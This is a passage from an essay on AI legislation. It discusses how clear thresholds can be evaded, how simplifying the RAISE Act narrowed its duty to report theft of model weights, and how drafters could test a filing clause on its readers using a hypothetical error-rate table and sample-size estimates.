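One objection to clear rules is that they help people who want to evade them. A developer that knows the exact limit can stop just short of it, while one facing a vague limit has to leave a margin. The objection is serious for companies with good lawyers and a lot to gain. But Raskolnikov's simulations point the other way, as does the experiment in which students were less willing to comply with a vague law than with a poorly enforced one. Neither can establish how a frontier developer would behave. A drafter could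 hedge by combining a clear threshold with a broad clause against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid it. Honest readers could mostly ignore that clause.

Simplifying a rule can also reduce the protection it gives. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the original RAISE Act required developers to report unauthorised access to model weights if it caused critical harm or raised the risk of it. Under the amended Act, which follows California's wording, they must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The new text is easier to apply and matches the other states' laws, but New York might learn of a theft too late to prevent the harm. The Digital Omnibus may also have reduced protection under the EU's AI Act, since it postponed duties and narrowed some of them. Anyone proposing a simpler text should therefore have to list the cases it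 no longer covers.

### Testing a draft on its readers

Drafters can find many of these problems before a law passes by giving the text to people who will have to apply it. A careful proofreader would catch some, such as the Illinois Act's reference to employees' reports "made under Section 30" when its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Misunderstandings are harder for drafters to spot because they already know what they meant.

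A test of the invented filing clause would need to include staff at AI developers, the lawyers who advise them, and managers at ordinary firms that use AI but fall outside the clause. The drafters would first write roughly eight short cases and agree on the answers. If they can't agree on a case, they should fix the clause before testing it. Some cases should test whether readers apply the clause too widely, such as the accountancy firm with a chatbot, and others whether they apply it too narrowly, such as a large developer that offers a new model through a subsidiary.

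Each reader would get either the old or the new wording, chosen at random, and could answer "must file", "need not file" or "can't tell". They should also point to the words they relied on, so that the drafters can see which phrase misled them. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI who wrongly think they must file | 30% | 15% |
| Developers' staff and lawyers who wrongly think the developer need not file | 5% | 12% |

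The new wording halves the overestimates but more than doubles the underestimates, so drafters who counted only overestimates would have judged it a success. Perhaps some developers' staff read that the clause does not cover a person who "builds a product" on a model, and stopped before the sentence about people who trained the model. The drafters could put the sentence about training first and test the clause again.

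About 120 users per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 12% would take about 250 lawyers and developers' staff per version, and there may not be that many who handle such filings. For this group, the drafters may learn more from watching 15 or 20 people work through the cases aloud, which can reveal a misleading phrase but won't give a reliable percentage.

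The drafters also have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. One developer that fails to report a dangerous model could do more harm than a thousand accountants who each file a needless form. The drafters should set these weights before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose ones that favour the wording they already like.
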